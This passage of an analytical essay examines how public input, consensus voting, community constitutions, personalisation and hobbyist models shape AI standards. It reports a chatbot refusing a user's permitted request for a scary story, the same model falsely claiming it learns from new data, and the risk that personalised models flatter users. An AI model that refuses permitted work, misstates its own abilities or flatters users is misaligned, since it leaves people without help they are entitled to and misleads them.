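A chatbot's tone is the easiest case. Users can often change it with one instruction, and little depends on it if they don't, so the second and third premises barely apply. The developer may choose the tone, including by copying a forum's taste. Users have a stronger claim to a say when they are under strain and have no choice about using the system. If a hospital uses a chatbot to arrange cancer appointments, its patients have a reasonable claim to a say in how it addresses them.

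A standard for offensive language is hard to set by vote because the people with the most at stake are often few. Suppose a word insults 5% of the population. If most of the other 95% don't mind it, a large majority will approve it, made up of people the word is never used against. Their votes are poor evidence of how much the word hurts, and they can outvote the same group every time. The people a word targets should therefore have more influence than their numbers would give them.

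That influence shouldn't be a veto over every use. Members of the group may disagree, and some may use the word with each other. A historian quoting an old newspaper and a teenager asking what an insult means also have a legitimate interest in how the chatbot responds. The group's claim is strongest against a chatbot that uses the word as an insult, and much weaker against one that explains or quotes it. A community's own assistant can be less strict about the word, since the community's members know the local rules.

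Switching chatbots helps least when the issue is politically controversial. A voter who gives up a partisan chatbot still lives under the government that its other users help elect. This supports Coyne's view that representative raters should decide such questions. A small community of raters has an even weaker claim to decide them than the developer, which at least owns the model.

A company could argue that its chatbot may endorse a candidate, just as a newspaper may. The comparison is reasonable if the company is open about its politics and people can easily find a rival chatbot. It is much less reasonable for a general assistant that people consult in private and expect to be even-handed, particularly if they cannot know whose judgements shaped its answers.

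When a question concerns one country's politics, the affected public is also easier to identify than usual, because it is mainly the people who live there. But they can't settle everything by majority vote. A governing party's supporters could vote to make a chatbot disparage the opposition, which would make it harder for the opposition to become a majority. Before putting other questions to a vote, a public process would need to protect the losing side's ability to make its case.

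## Rules written by communities and agreement across groups

One way to protect the losing side of a vote is to adopt only rules that people on both sides accept. Several organisations have used this idea to let a group of people write a constitution for an AI model. A typical project has six steps:

1. Participants write short statements about how the model should behave. The organisers supply a few examples and remove duplicates, abuse and nonsense.
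2. Participants vote on one another's statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass".
3. Software sorts the participants into opinion groups according to how they voted.
4. The organisers keep the statements that every group tends to support and reword them as principles.
5. A developer trains a model on the principles, or instructs an existing model to follow them.
6. The developer tests whether the model behaves differently.

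Much of this work relies on Polis, an open-source voting tool that Taiwan used in a national debate about regulating Uber. The software places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then divides them into two to five groups (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It does not use age, income or party to form the groups.

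### How Polis scores a statement

Polis ranks statements by group-aware consensus. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement:

(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

It then multiplies the groups' estimates together. The added 1 and 2 give a group that hasn't voted a neutral estimate of one half and make little difference once the group has cast many votes. A "pass" counts as a vote but not as agreement, so it lowers the score as much as a "disagree" does.

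Suppose Polis finds one group of 900 people and another of 100, and everyone votes on two proposed rules:

| | Support among the 900 | Support among the 100 | Overall support | Product | Polis's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 80% | 20% | 74% | 0.16 | 0.165 |
| Second rule | 65% | 60% | 64.5% | 0.39 | 0.389 |

The first rule has more supporters, but the second ranks higher because most people in both groups accept it.

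The formula only ranks statements, so the organisers must also choose a minimum score. In the exercise that Anthropic helped to run in 2023, the cut-off came to 0.723, and neither of these rules would have passed. With two groups, a statement needed support from at least 72% of each group, or from 85% of each if both supported it equally. The same cut-off is much stricter when Polis finds more groups. With five, equal support would have had to reach 94%.

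With a low cut-off, a statement can pass even though most of one group rejects it, since 100% of one group and 39% of the other also gives 0.39. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, found a related oddity. They imagine groups of 70 and 30 people and two statements that each have 60 supporters:

| | Supporters among the 70 | Supporters among the 30 | Product | Lowest group's support |
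|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even support | 42 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 0.36 | 60% |
| Uneven support | 30 (43%) | 30 (100%) | 0.43 | 43% |

Polis's formula ranks the second statement higher, although most of the larger group doesn't support it. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores each statement by its lowest level of support in any group, so it ranks the first statement higher.

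### When a small group can block a rule

Polis's makers intended small groups to have a good deal of power. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, even one small group that is united against a statement can prevent it from scoring well. If 95% of a group of 900 and 10% of a group of 100 support a rule, it has 86.5% support overall, but multiplying the two groups' rates of support gives only 0.095. A rule that half of each group supports would rank above it, with 0.25.

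An even smaller group could block a rule. If the software put 20 hostile people out of 1,000 in a group of their own, a rule that everyone else supported would score about 0.05.

Whether this is good depends on who is blocking the rule. If the 100 are the targets of a slur, the veto gives them protection that a majority vote would deny them. If they admire extreme fasting, they could block a rule against encouraging it, and the formula would treat their objection the same way. When a group blocks a rule, the developer's own rules or the model's existing behavior determine what the model does, so blocking isn't neutral either.

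The people with the most at stake may also have no veto, because Polis forms groups from votes on all the statements together. For example, a word might target one person in ten in each of the two groups. If those people all oppose a rule that permits the word and everyone else supports it, the rule has 90% support in both groups. Its score of about 0.81 would have comfortably passed the 2023 cut-off.

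The result depends on how the software draws the groups, and the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* acknowledges that there is no one "right way" to do this. An organiser who wanted a veto might tell supporters to vote alike on many statements so that the software would put them in their own group.

Blair and colleagues propose scoring statements without relying on a single division into groups. To score a statement, their method takes each of the other statements in turn, splits people into those who approve of it and those who don't, and checks how well the statement being scored does on both sides. The final score is the average over all these splits. One version is equivalent to adding up how much each pair of a statement's supporters disagree about the other statements. In tests on French election surveys and a Polis discussion, the new scores were much less sensitive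 to missing votes than Polis's own.

In that version, only supporters' votes affect the score, so opponents gain nothing by being united. Admirers of fasting lose their veto, but so do the people the slur targets. Blair and colleagues mention a line of research that conflicts with this approach because it holds that large, like-minded groups should be able to veto proposals.

### Anthropic's public constitution

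Anthropic ran its 2023 exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public involvement in AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults wrote and voted on principles for a chatbot. The participants matched the US population by age, gender, income and region.

To reduce spam, the researchers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. The researchers thought this would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. But hearing of a product takes much less interest than reading about it and discussing it, so the sample probably under-represented people with little interest in AI.

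The organisers made many of the decisions. They wrote 21 statements to start the process, and participants submitted 1,127. The organisers then removed duplicates, unclear or offensive statements, and some requests that training on principles couldn't fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements. On average, each participant voted on fewer than 40 of the 275, so the software had to fill in most of the votes it used to sort people into two groups.

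The researchers then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They did this to make the two texts comparable and the training more likely to work. After merging similar statements, they had 75 principles.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and the needs of people with disabilities. It had no close match for Anthropic's principles about avoiding the appearance of medical expertise or choosing answers suitable for children.

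The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Another test checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when it has too little information to answer a question. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased in all nine of that test's categories, including age, religion and disability.

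This is fairly good evidence that changing the constitution changed the model, though there was only one model for each constitution. It is weak evidence that having the public write the principles reduces bias, because a company could have written the same ones. The main reason to ask the public is that people have a right to a say, which the bias scores don't measure.

Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. The models' scores on harm differed by only 22 points, which means the higher-scoring model would win about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this a harmlessness score in their text and a harmfulness score in their table, so it is unclear which model was rated less harmful.

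The public's model answered some factual questions that the model trained on Anthropic's text avoided. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to give a view. But the public's model refused political opinion questions more often. Both tendencies fit a constitution that favours facts and impartiality.

### Why broad agreement favours vague rules

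Much of the public's constitution is hard to disagree with. Under its principles, the AI should choose the response with "the most good qualities", or the most "worthwhile" or "acceptable" one. But the groups split over two opposing statements, one putting the common good ahead of individual rights and the other putting individual liberty first, and neither passed. Guidance on that conflict could have been far more useful to a model than a principle about being worthwhile.

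Agreement was high overall, and on the typical statement the shares of people who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation in AI could therefore overcome partisan divides. It might, but a conservative and a progressive can both vote for a statement containing the word "fair" and mean different things by it.

The disagreement then reappears when the model applies the rule. One principle was to choose the response that is "least scary". When a user requested a very scary story about death, the public's model refused and the other model wrote one. The participants may have wanted a chatbot that doesn't threaten people, and it seems unlikely that most of them wanted it to refuse to write scary stories.

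Another principle favoured responses that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model said "Absolutely!" and claimed to become smarter as it saw more data. The other model answered, more accurately, that it didn't learn from new experiences. The researchers chose prompts likely to reveal differences, so these examples don't show how often such problems occur.

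The principles can also conflict. One favours going along with a conversation "without filter", while another favours the least toxic response. The constitution doesn't rank them, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. They also think participants should have seen examples of a model's behaviour to help them tell what a principle would do.

Agreement across groups can be substantive. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports on ten teams that the company paid to test ways of involving the public. One team, Collective Dialogues, worked with American participants to produce guidelines that each had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccine information. But few people would object to one of the most popular clauses, whatever policy they wanted. It had 85% support on average and was roughly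 that the policy should expand and change as AI improves.

Agreement may not be the right aim. *Computing Consensus* (2026), a study of the organisation behind Polis, argues that technologists who claim they can save democracy are also promoting a particular idea of democracy. An election, for example, lets voters choose between clear programmes that many of them oppose. A tool for finding common ground is less useful when a community has to make that kind of choice.

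### Communities that wrote their own rules

After the 2023 exercise, the Collective Intelligence Project built a version for groups that want their own model. Its *Community Models* describes how members propose and vote on principles in Polis, and how group-aware consensus selects them. The system checks each question against the constitution, drafts an answer, compares the draft with the principles and revises it, all without retraining a model.

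This makes it easy for a group to change its rules, but instructions can't supply a skill that the underlying model lacks. For example, a principle that requires answers in Sinhala won't improve the model's Sinhala. This limit could matter for one of the three groups in the main trials, journalists in Sri Lanka who cover technology policy. They wanted a model that was fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English and could explain technical ideas through local examples.

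The second group consisted of Nigerian social media influencers. They wanted the model to warn about possible ethical problems, respect the country's different cultures and religions, and suggest local solutions before outside help.

The third was the Second Life Project, a community of people returning from long prison terms. Its members knew that therapists who work for parole departments can pass on what they hear to parole agents. They therefore wrote in their constitution that the model should always put legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer. Otherwise, someone who has accidentally broken a parole condition might follow the usual advice to be open with the officer and end up in more trouble.

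The Collective Intelligence Project thinks outside expert panels would probably have missed this. A defence lawyer might well have known it, but a typical rater would have had little reason to think of it. A national vote could also have rejected the rule if someone had proposed it, because most participants would have no experience of parole and might choose "pass", which Polis's formula counts the same as opposition.

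All three groups finished their constitutions and got a working model, but many participants hardly used it afterwards. The Collective Intelligence Project offers several reasons. People tend to use chatbots alone, for whatever they need at that moment, and they can usually get a suitable answer from an ordinary chatbot by describing what they want. The groups also tended to start with abstract values, such as fairness, rather than with specific answers that existing chatbots got wrong.

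The organisation concluded that communities should write rules for systems that individuals can't adjust, such as a school district's AI tutor, a hospital's triage system or a court's legal tools. Three small trials can't establish this, but it fits the argument that people have the strongest claim to a say in a system when they can't switch to another. Low use doesn't mean the rules were bad. The legal-counsel rule, for example, could be valuable in a chatbot that a parole department required people to use, though the department might not want to adopt the rule.

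Other groups have since published models through the same site. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Model Library* includes one for Moroccan entrepreneurs, one from a university class and one based on quotations from the film director Werner Herzog. Most entries don't give the number of voters, so a "community" may be a large network or a few friends.

### OpenAI's public input

OpenAI asked people to judge examples instead of principles. *Collective alignment* (2025) explains how the company compared its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

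Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, with four answers to each. Three reflected different opinions about how to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the answers and explained their rankings. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, so OpenAI could see where the public disagreed with the document.

Participants agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would agree with participants 50% of the time. The figure is only indirect evidence that people agree with the Model Spec, because the AI model had to interpret the spec's vague passages. Earlier training on human preferences may also have raised the model's agreement with participants, regardless of what the spec said. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content,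 and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals. In the other, an AI model looked for patterns, wrote new rules and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. The automated method could handle far more responses, but it missed things. For example, only the researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

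OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, and one of those it adopted clarified the rule on political persuasion. The earlier text allowed "general persuasive political content". The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of the politician, party or campaign. A user can ask for a speech in favour of a candidate, but the model should refuse to write a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn them against the mayor.

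OpenAI didn't adopt two larger changes that many participants wanted. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's announcement, lists them as political content tailored to particular people and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale targeting, and postponed the erotica until it had better safeguards.

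These are reasonable grounds for caution. Participants judged one answer at a time, and a persuasive letter that looks harmless by itself could be dangerous if a campaign sent a different version to every voter. But the decisions also show that, in Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about what people want and OpenAI kept the authority to decide. The company lists legitimacy among the exercise's limitations, because people may find the automated steps hard to interpret. It also didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

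### Wikipedia editors and their own scale

Editors of the Dutch Wikipedia developed a standard by arguing about particular articles. *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream* (Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the editors worked with developers on a model that grades articles. The project began in 2019, when some editors heard that the English Wikipedia had such a model and wanted one too.

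The developers needed a quality scale to train the model on, but the Dutch editors didn't have a complete one. They had labels for the best articles and the most basic ones, but had been discussing the levels in between since 2004 without agreeing. They were unwilling to adopt the English scale, partly because the two communities had different cultures and guidelines for writing articles.

The developers therefore proposed a deliberately crude scale from A to E, in which an article's length determined whether it got a C. They trained a model on the scale, then asked editors to comment on the model's grades for 100 articles. One editor thought an article met the formal criteria for a C but deserved a D because it relied on a single report. The editors used comments like this to write a second version of the scale, which required at least one source for a D and a fact box for a C.

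Three editors then graded each of another 100 articles and disagreed about 56. Some had applied the rule about sources very strictly, which lowered the grades of apparently good articles that cited sources in an older style. After discussing these cases, the editors moved the requirement up to the C level and accepted more kinds of sources. The final model was trained on only 160 articles and gave the right grade 80.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

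If the editors had voted on the rule about sources in Polis and split into two camps, the rule would have got a low score and the organisers would have dropped it. Here the disagreement led the editors to a more precise rule. Their method takes much longer, though, and would be hard to use with 1,000 strangers who don't share a project.

The editors could also keep correcting the standard after the model was running. Those who switched on the tool saw its grades while they worked and could report odd ones on a dedicated page. Each week, an experienced editor discussed the reports and passed them to the developers. If a grade was wrong, the developers could fix the model. If the model had followed a bad rule, the editors could change the rule. Sometimes the grade was right, and the discussion helped an editor understand why.

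The Dutch editors who wrote this standard also had it applied to their own articles, so they had both a reason to notice its faults and the power to correct them. They could see a bad grade at the top of an article they had written, whereas hardly any of LAION's volunteers could have seen how their scores affected Stable Diffusion's training data.

Halfaker and colleagues were assessing their own work, which limits the evidence. One of them was the editor who coordinated the reports, and the others helped to build the model. Only a small group of editors took part, and some other editors had objected at the start because they feared losing control to AI. Wikipedia's readers weren't involved, although grades that influence which articles editors improve will eventually affect readers.

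## One shared standard or many

The Dutch editors needed a single scale because they all work on the same articles. People who use a chatbot rarely see each other's conversations, so a developer could allow several definitions of quality instead of looking for one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to build a model that represents people with different values.

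### One poem, three kinds of pluralism

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a rhyming poem about the death of a dog and asks whether it is good. Of 100 readers, 60 would find it moving, 30 would find it sentimental, and 10 would object to the forced rhymes.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. A steerable model answers from a viewpoint that someone specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

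| Form | What the poet gets | What someone must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | All three opinions | Which opinions are reasonable |
| Steerable | The opinion of whichever kind of reader the poet names | Which viewpoints the model may adopt |
| Distributional | One opinion, with a 60%, 30% or 10% chance of each | Whose opinions to match |

The Overton reply is probably the most useful to a poet who wants to revise. It can mislead if it gives a rare objection as much space as a common one, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each opinion has. It also doesn't help a magazine decide whether to accept the poem.

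The magazine could steer the model towards its own taste, for example by telling it to judge as an editor of formal verse, but the model might then imitate a stereotype of such editors. Checking its verdicts may not reveal this. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how well models follow an organisation's policy and found that, in one domain, models with very different scores for following the policy's reasoning were about equally accurate. A model might reject the same poems as the editor, but for being sentimental when the editor's reason was bad rhymes. The mistake would appear only when someone submitted a sentimental poem with perfect rhymes.

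Unlike a robust lottery, a model built for distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as the population does. This suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but a poet who asked three times would have a 76% chance of getting at least two different verdicts. The model would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

Some models already vary in their taste without anyone intending it. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models which of two jokes was funnier, for every pair from a set of 50. The choices included cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A) that random slips around a single ranking couldn't explain. Fitting the choices of five of the models required a mixture of rankings. Two users who ask the same question may therefore get answers that follow different standards,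 in proportions that need not match those in any group of people.

### Choosing the jury

A forum moderator can't give a comment three verdicts, because it either stays up or comes down. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed that whoever uses a classifier should choose whose judgement counts. Their system needs a dataset that records each rater's own scores, along with details such as gender, race and politics. It then works in four steps:

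1. A model learns to predict how each rater would score a comment that nobody has rated.
2. The moderator allocates the seats on a jury, for example to six women and six men.
3. The system picks raters who fit those seats, predicts their scores and averages them.
4. It repeats this with other raters who fit, and takes the median of the averages as the verdict.

The allocation of jurors can decide the outcome. If women would give a comment 3 points for toxicity and men would give it 1, a jury of two women and ten men averages 1.33, while an even split averages 2. A forum that removes comments at 2 points would keep the comment under the first jury and remove it under the second. The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which shows the moderator how much the verdict depends on the jury's makeup.

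Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries of raters. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the juries implied by the original dataset, and they changed 14% of the classifications. This is good evidence that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show that the new classifications were better.

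The comparison with a real jury also overstates the similarity. The moderator picks the "jurors", which are predictions of how people who once labelled some comments would judge a case they never hear about. In Coyne's terms, the jurors supply evidence while the moderator keeps the authority. Gordon and colleagues defend the method as progress in the hands of a "well-intentioned actor". A moderator with other intentions could choose people who don't mind insults, though the list of jurors would at least record that choice.

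A later method, presented in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), predicted ratings at least as well as jury learning and trained about twice as fast. Its gains were clearest on a safety dataset whose raters often disagreed.

"Jury" has come to mean a panel of AI models. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three models from different companies scored diagnoses because experts couldn't score them all. The models were consistently stricter than the experts. The AI jury in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) consistently came closer to the annotators' average score than the weaker annotators did, but rarely closer than the best one. These panels are a cheaper way to estimate an average, whereas Gordon and colleagues wanted people to decide whose scores to average.

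### A model for each person

A developer could go further and give each user a personal standard. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes this as steerable pluralism, with the model steered toward the user's own values. Gârbacea argues for this approach in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026).

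Like Gölz and colleagues, Gârbacea objects that pooled ratings serve an average user who may not exist. An engineer fixing a program and a student learning to write one want different explanations, and a compromise may suit neither. If people split 60 to 40 on each of three unrelated matters, such as formality, length and the use of examples, a model that always follows the majority fully suits only 22% of them.

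Gârbacea thinks personal models would help people with unusual tastes without making anyone else worse off, and cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP. Because LaMP is a benchmark for personalised language tasks, it may overstate the benefit for ordinary requests. Using Arena votes, Fradkin and colleagues estimated a smaller benefit.

Cost is becoming a weaker objection to tailoring models to individual users. A developer can describe the user's preferences in the prompt, or keep one large model and add a small adapter for each person. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of adapters from one graphics processor.

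### Who sets the limits and the default

Gârbacea doesn't want everything to be personal, and sorts a model's behaviour into three categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Suitable for personalisation | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Suitable only with safeguards | Sensitive subjects, questions about values, vulnerable users |
| The same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety information, content that could harm people |

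Someone has to draw these lines, and the poet's request is hard to place. Gentle wording is a matter of tone, but whether a magazine is likely to accept the poem is closer to a matter of fact. If the poet rewards praise, a personal model may learn to call every poem ready to publish. Gârbacea suggests setting the limits through open deliberation and letting people contest them. Personalisation leaves fewer questions to decide collectively, but some of the most disputed ones remain.

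Someone also has to decide how the model treats a user it has no information about. Defaults can strongly affect what people choose. In a 2003 experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 82% of people said they would be organ donors when they had to opt out, compared with 42% when they had to opt in. A chatbot's default style is probably easier to override, because a user who dislikes an answer can immediately ask for a different one. This is one reason the groups that wrote their own constitutions hardly used the resulting models. But a user has to know what to ask for, and someone who has only seen free verse from a chatbot may not think to request a sonnet.

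A model that learns from behaviour could adapt without anyone changing a setting, but it would reduce people's privacy. Gârbacea notes that a company can infer people's politics or health from seemingly harmless preferences.

Personal models would also make fringe tastes, such as a forum's enthusiasm for extreme fasting, less likely to reach strangers, but each enthusiast might get a model that always agrees with them. Gârbacea would forbid harmful advice whatever the user prefers and require personal models to present other points of view.

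It is fairly easy to state a rule against dangerous diets, but harder to detect a model that slowly narrows what someone reads or makes their existing opinions so comfortable that they never reconsider them. Gârbacea argues that these risks are manageable but doesn't measure them. Shared models carry the opposite risk. In one study that Gârbacea cites, extensive use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

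### When personal agents share a budget

The claim that nobody loses from personalisation is most plausible when one person's answer doesn't affect anyone else. It is less plausible for agents (AI models that carry out tasks such as booking a trip), because several people's agents may need the same thing.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two arrangements in 77 simulated scenarios. In one, a single agent served everyone. In the other, each person had their own agent, and the agents could exchange messages. The results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible outcome, were:

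| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent each | One agent each, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for everyone in groups of 4 or 8 |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 95% |

In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together. One person made a specific request, such as having only a side dish, and the single agent followed it about twice as often as the separate agents did. The separate agents nearly always sent the request to whichever agent placed the order, but it often arrived after that agent had completed the order. Agents also overrode one another's edits in most runs.

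The remedies were simple. In the clinic, the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives. For group orders, they blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages, which raised the success rate from 46% to 73% on reruns of orders that Opus 5 had got wrong.

The study tests whether agents with different clients can coordinate. Its agents didn't have personal tastes, so it is not direct evidence against personalised chatbots. The remedies suggest that much of the loss comes from poor procedure. People can have their own agents and still need a common rule for whatever they share. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a leader or a set of instructions won't always be available when agents meet outside a laboratory.

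### Models that hobbyists adapt

Communities that adapt open models already use many standards. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reports that Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, had about 221,000 adapters and 10,000 complete models by January 2025.

The best argument for this variety is that hobbyists fill gaps that large developers leave. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who make image models, mostly as a hobby. One asked Stable Diffusion XL for a hanbok, the traditional Korean dress, and got either a Japanese kimono or something unrelated. The hobbyist then collected pictures of hanbok, labelled them by hand and trained a model that could draw one.

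Seventeen of the 19 interviewees relied heavily on communities, usually private groups on the chat service Discord. Members tested each other's models, found errors and recommended models to build on. The communities' rules mostly protected fellow creators. Someone who copied another member's model or failed to give credit could lose their membership. But one interviewee's group did not strictly enforce rules against models that could produce explicit harmful images, unless the harm affected a member.

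That is one person's account, but it illustrates a general weakness of community standards. Outsiders have no part in enforcing them. Twelve of the interviewees wanted platforms to ban seriously harmful models. The other seven had reservations about strict rules, largely because they couldn't be sure their own models were safe. They didn't know everything about the models they had built on, and they lost control of their work once other people downloaded it.

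A community's standard can also spread through its tools. Anyone who trains an adapter needs captions for every picture, and many hobbyists use a program to write them. Wagner and Cetinic could identify the captioning program for about 11,000 of Civitai's 40,000 most downloaded models. More than 70% of those matched programs trained on the labels of Danbooru, an anime image board with many sexually explicit labels and few for nature or art history.

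Danbooru's anime vocabulary suits anime fans, but 42.6% of the models that imitated real people also contained its labels. About half the models with readable captions had at least one sexual label, and 5.6% had terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. These labels show that one site's way of describing pictures, and women in particular, had reached people who may never have visited the site, though a label in a caption doesn't prove what a model draws.

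### One maker's scores

Pony Diffusion V6 XL shows how one person's taste can spread. It is a hobbyist adaptation of Stable Diffusion XL that specialises in cartoon animals and people. Its maker, AstraliteHeart (2024), explains its quality labels in *What is score_9 and how to use it in Pony Diffusion*.

Early versions of the model used votes from image boards to judge quality. AstraliteHeart found that people also voted for sexual content and favourite characters, and that a score of 100 could be exceptional on one site and average on another. For version 6, AstraliteHeart therefore joked about being the obvious impartial judge and alone rated about 20,000 pictures from 1 to 5 over several weeks.

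AstraliteHeart then trained a scorer on the ratings and used it on the rest of the pictures, as LAION had done. *Towards Pony Diffusion V7* reports that this work reduced about 10 million pictures to 2.6 million. Captions for the best of these pictures included the label "score_9", and captions for slightly worse pictures included "score_8". Users could request good pictures by adding the labels to a prompt.

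This is more open than a hidden filter, because users can see the labels and leave them out. But a mistake in the captions taught the model to respond to a string of six labels together, so users had to paste in the whole string. PurpleSmartAI, the organisation AstraliteHeart founded, calls the string an "opinionated default prompt template" on its *Pony Diffusion V6* page, and its Discord bot adds it automatically. AstraliteHeart acknowledges that the labels have some bias and suggests sometimes leaving them out when using an adapter for a particular style.

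Other people built on Pony. By January 2025, a collection of styles for the model was the second most downloaded adapter on Civitai, with about 520,000 downloads. PurpleSmartAI's *Pony Diffusion V6 XL* sets out the model's licence, which also covers models derived from it. Paid services need permission to run Pony or any of these derived models.

Another developer later used the scoring system in its own model. ComfyUI Wiki's *Anima* describes an anime generator from CircleStone Labs that accepts two sets of quality labels, one based on human scores and the other on the scorer for Pony's seventh version. AstraliteHeart had planned to add ratings from side-by-side comparisons to that version, so its scorer may reflect more people's taste than the earlier one.

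Some of Anima's users were unhappy with the labels. In *Pony scoring system concerns*, the forum user shiboishi complained that they produced a recognisable "Pony AI slop" look and overpowered the artist's style a user had requested. Shiboishi thought leaving out the high scores would not solve the problem, because the model had learned to associate them with good anatomy. CircleStone replied that the labels were entirely optional because it had dropped them at random half the time during training.

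A few complaints are weak evidence about most users, and neither side offered a controlled comparison. CircleStone could test the claim by generating pictures from the same prompts with and without the labels, then asking people to rate anatomy and style separately. If anatomy got worse without the labels, users would have to accept some of Pony's taste to get a competent drawing.

### When a niche model becomes infrastructure

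A hobbyist who gives away an image model for drawing ponies isn't obliged to let the public vote on what a good pony looks like. That changes if other people come to depend on the model for their work and can't easily replace it.

Dependence is a better test than downloads alone of whether a model has become a shared standard. A million people might choose Pony because they like its style, and each could delete it tomorrow. But an adapter works only with a compatible model, so every popular adapter for Pony gives its users another reason to stay. Someone who has built 50 of them would have to retrain them all to switch to an incompatible model.

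It also matters whether people know what they are using. Anima's documentation lists the Pony labels, and a hobbyist has since retrained Anima without score labels. Danbooru's vocabulary is harder to notice, because people who download an adapter rarely see the captions it was trained on. By this test, the captioning programs have a stronger claim to be infrastructure than Pony does, even though far fewer people could name one.

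Whoever brings a niche standard to a wider public should bear the main responsibility. AstraliteHeart couldn't have consulted everyone who might use a model derived from Pony, but a company that builds the scorer into a general image service knows roughly who its customers are. It can tell them about the scorer, test its effects and let them turn it off.

This works only if the company can trace what it has adopted. One interviewee told Kang and colleagues that there were no "authentic models" on Civitai, because people make new ones by merging others that are often mixtures themselves. Makers therefore need to record their sources and rating methods before release, because later corrections may not reach the copies. Wagner and Cetinic report that after Civitai banned models that imitate real people, about 5,000 of them reappeared on Hugging Face.
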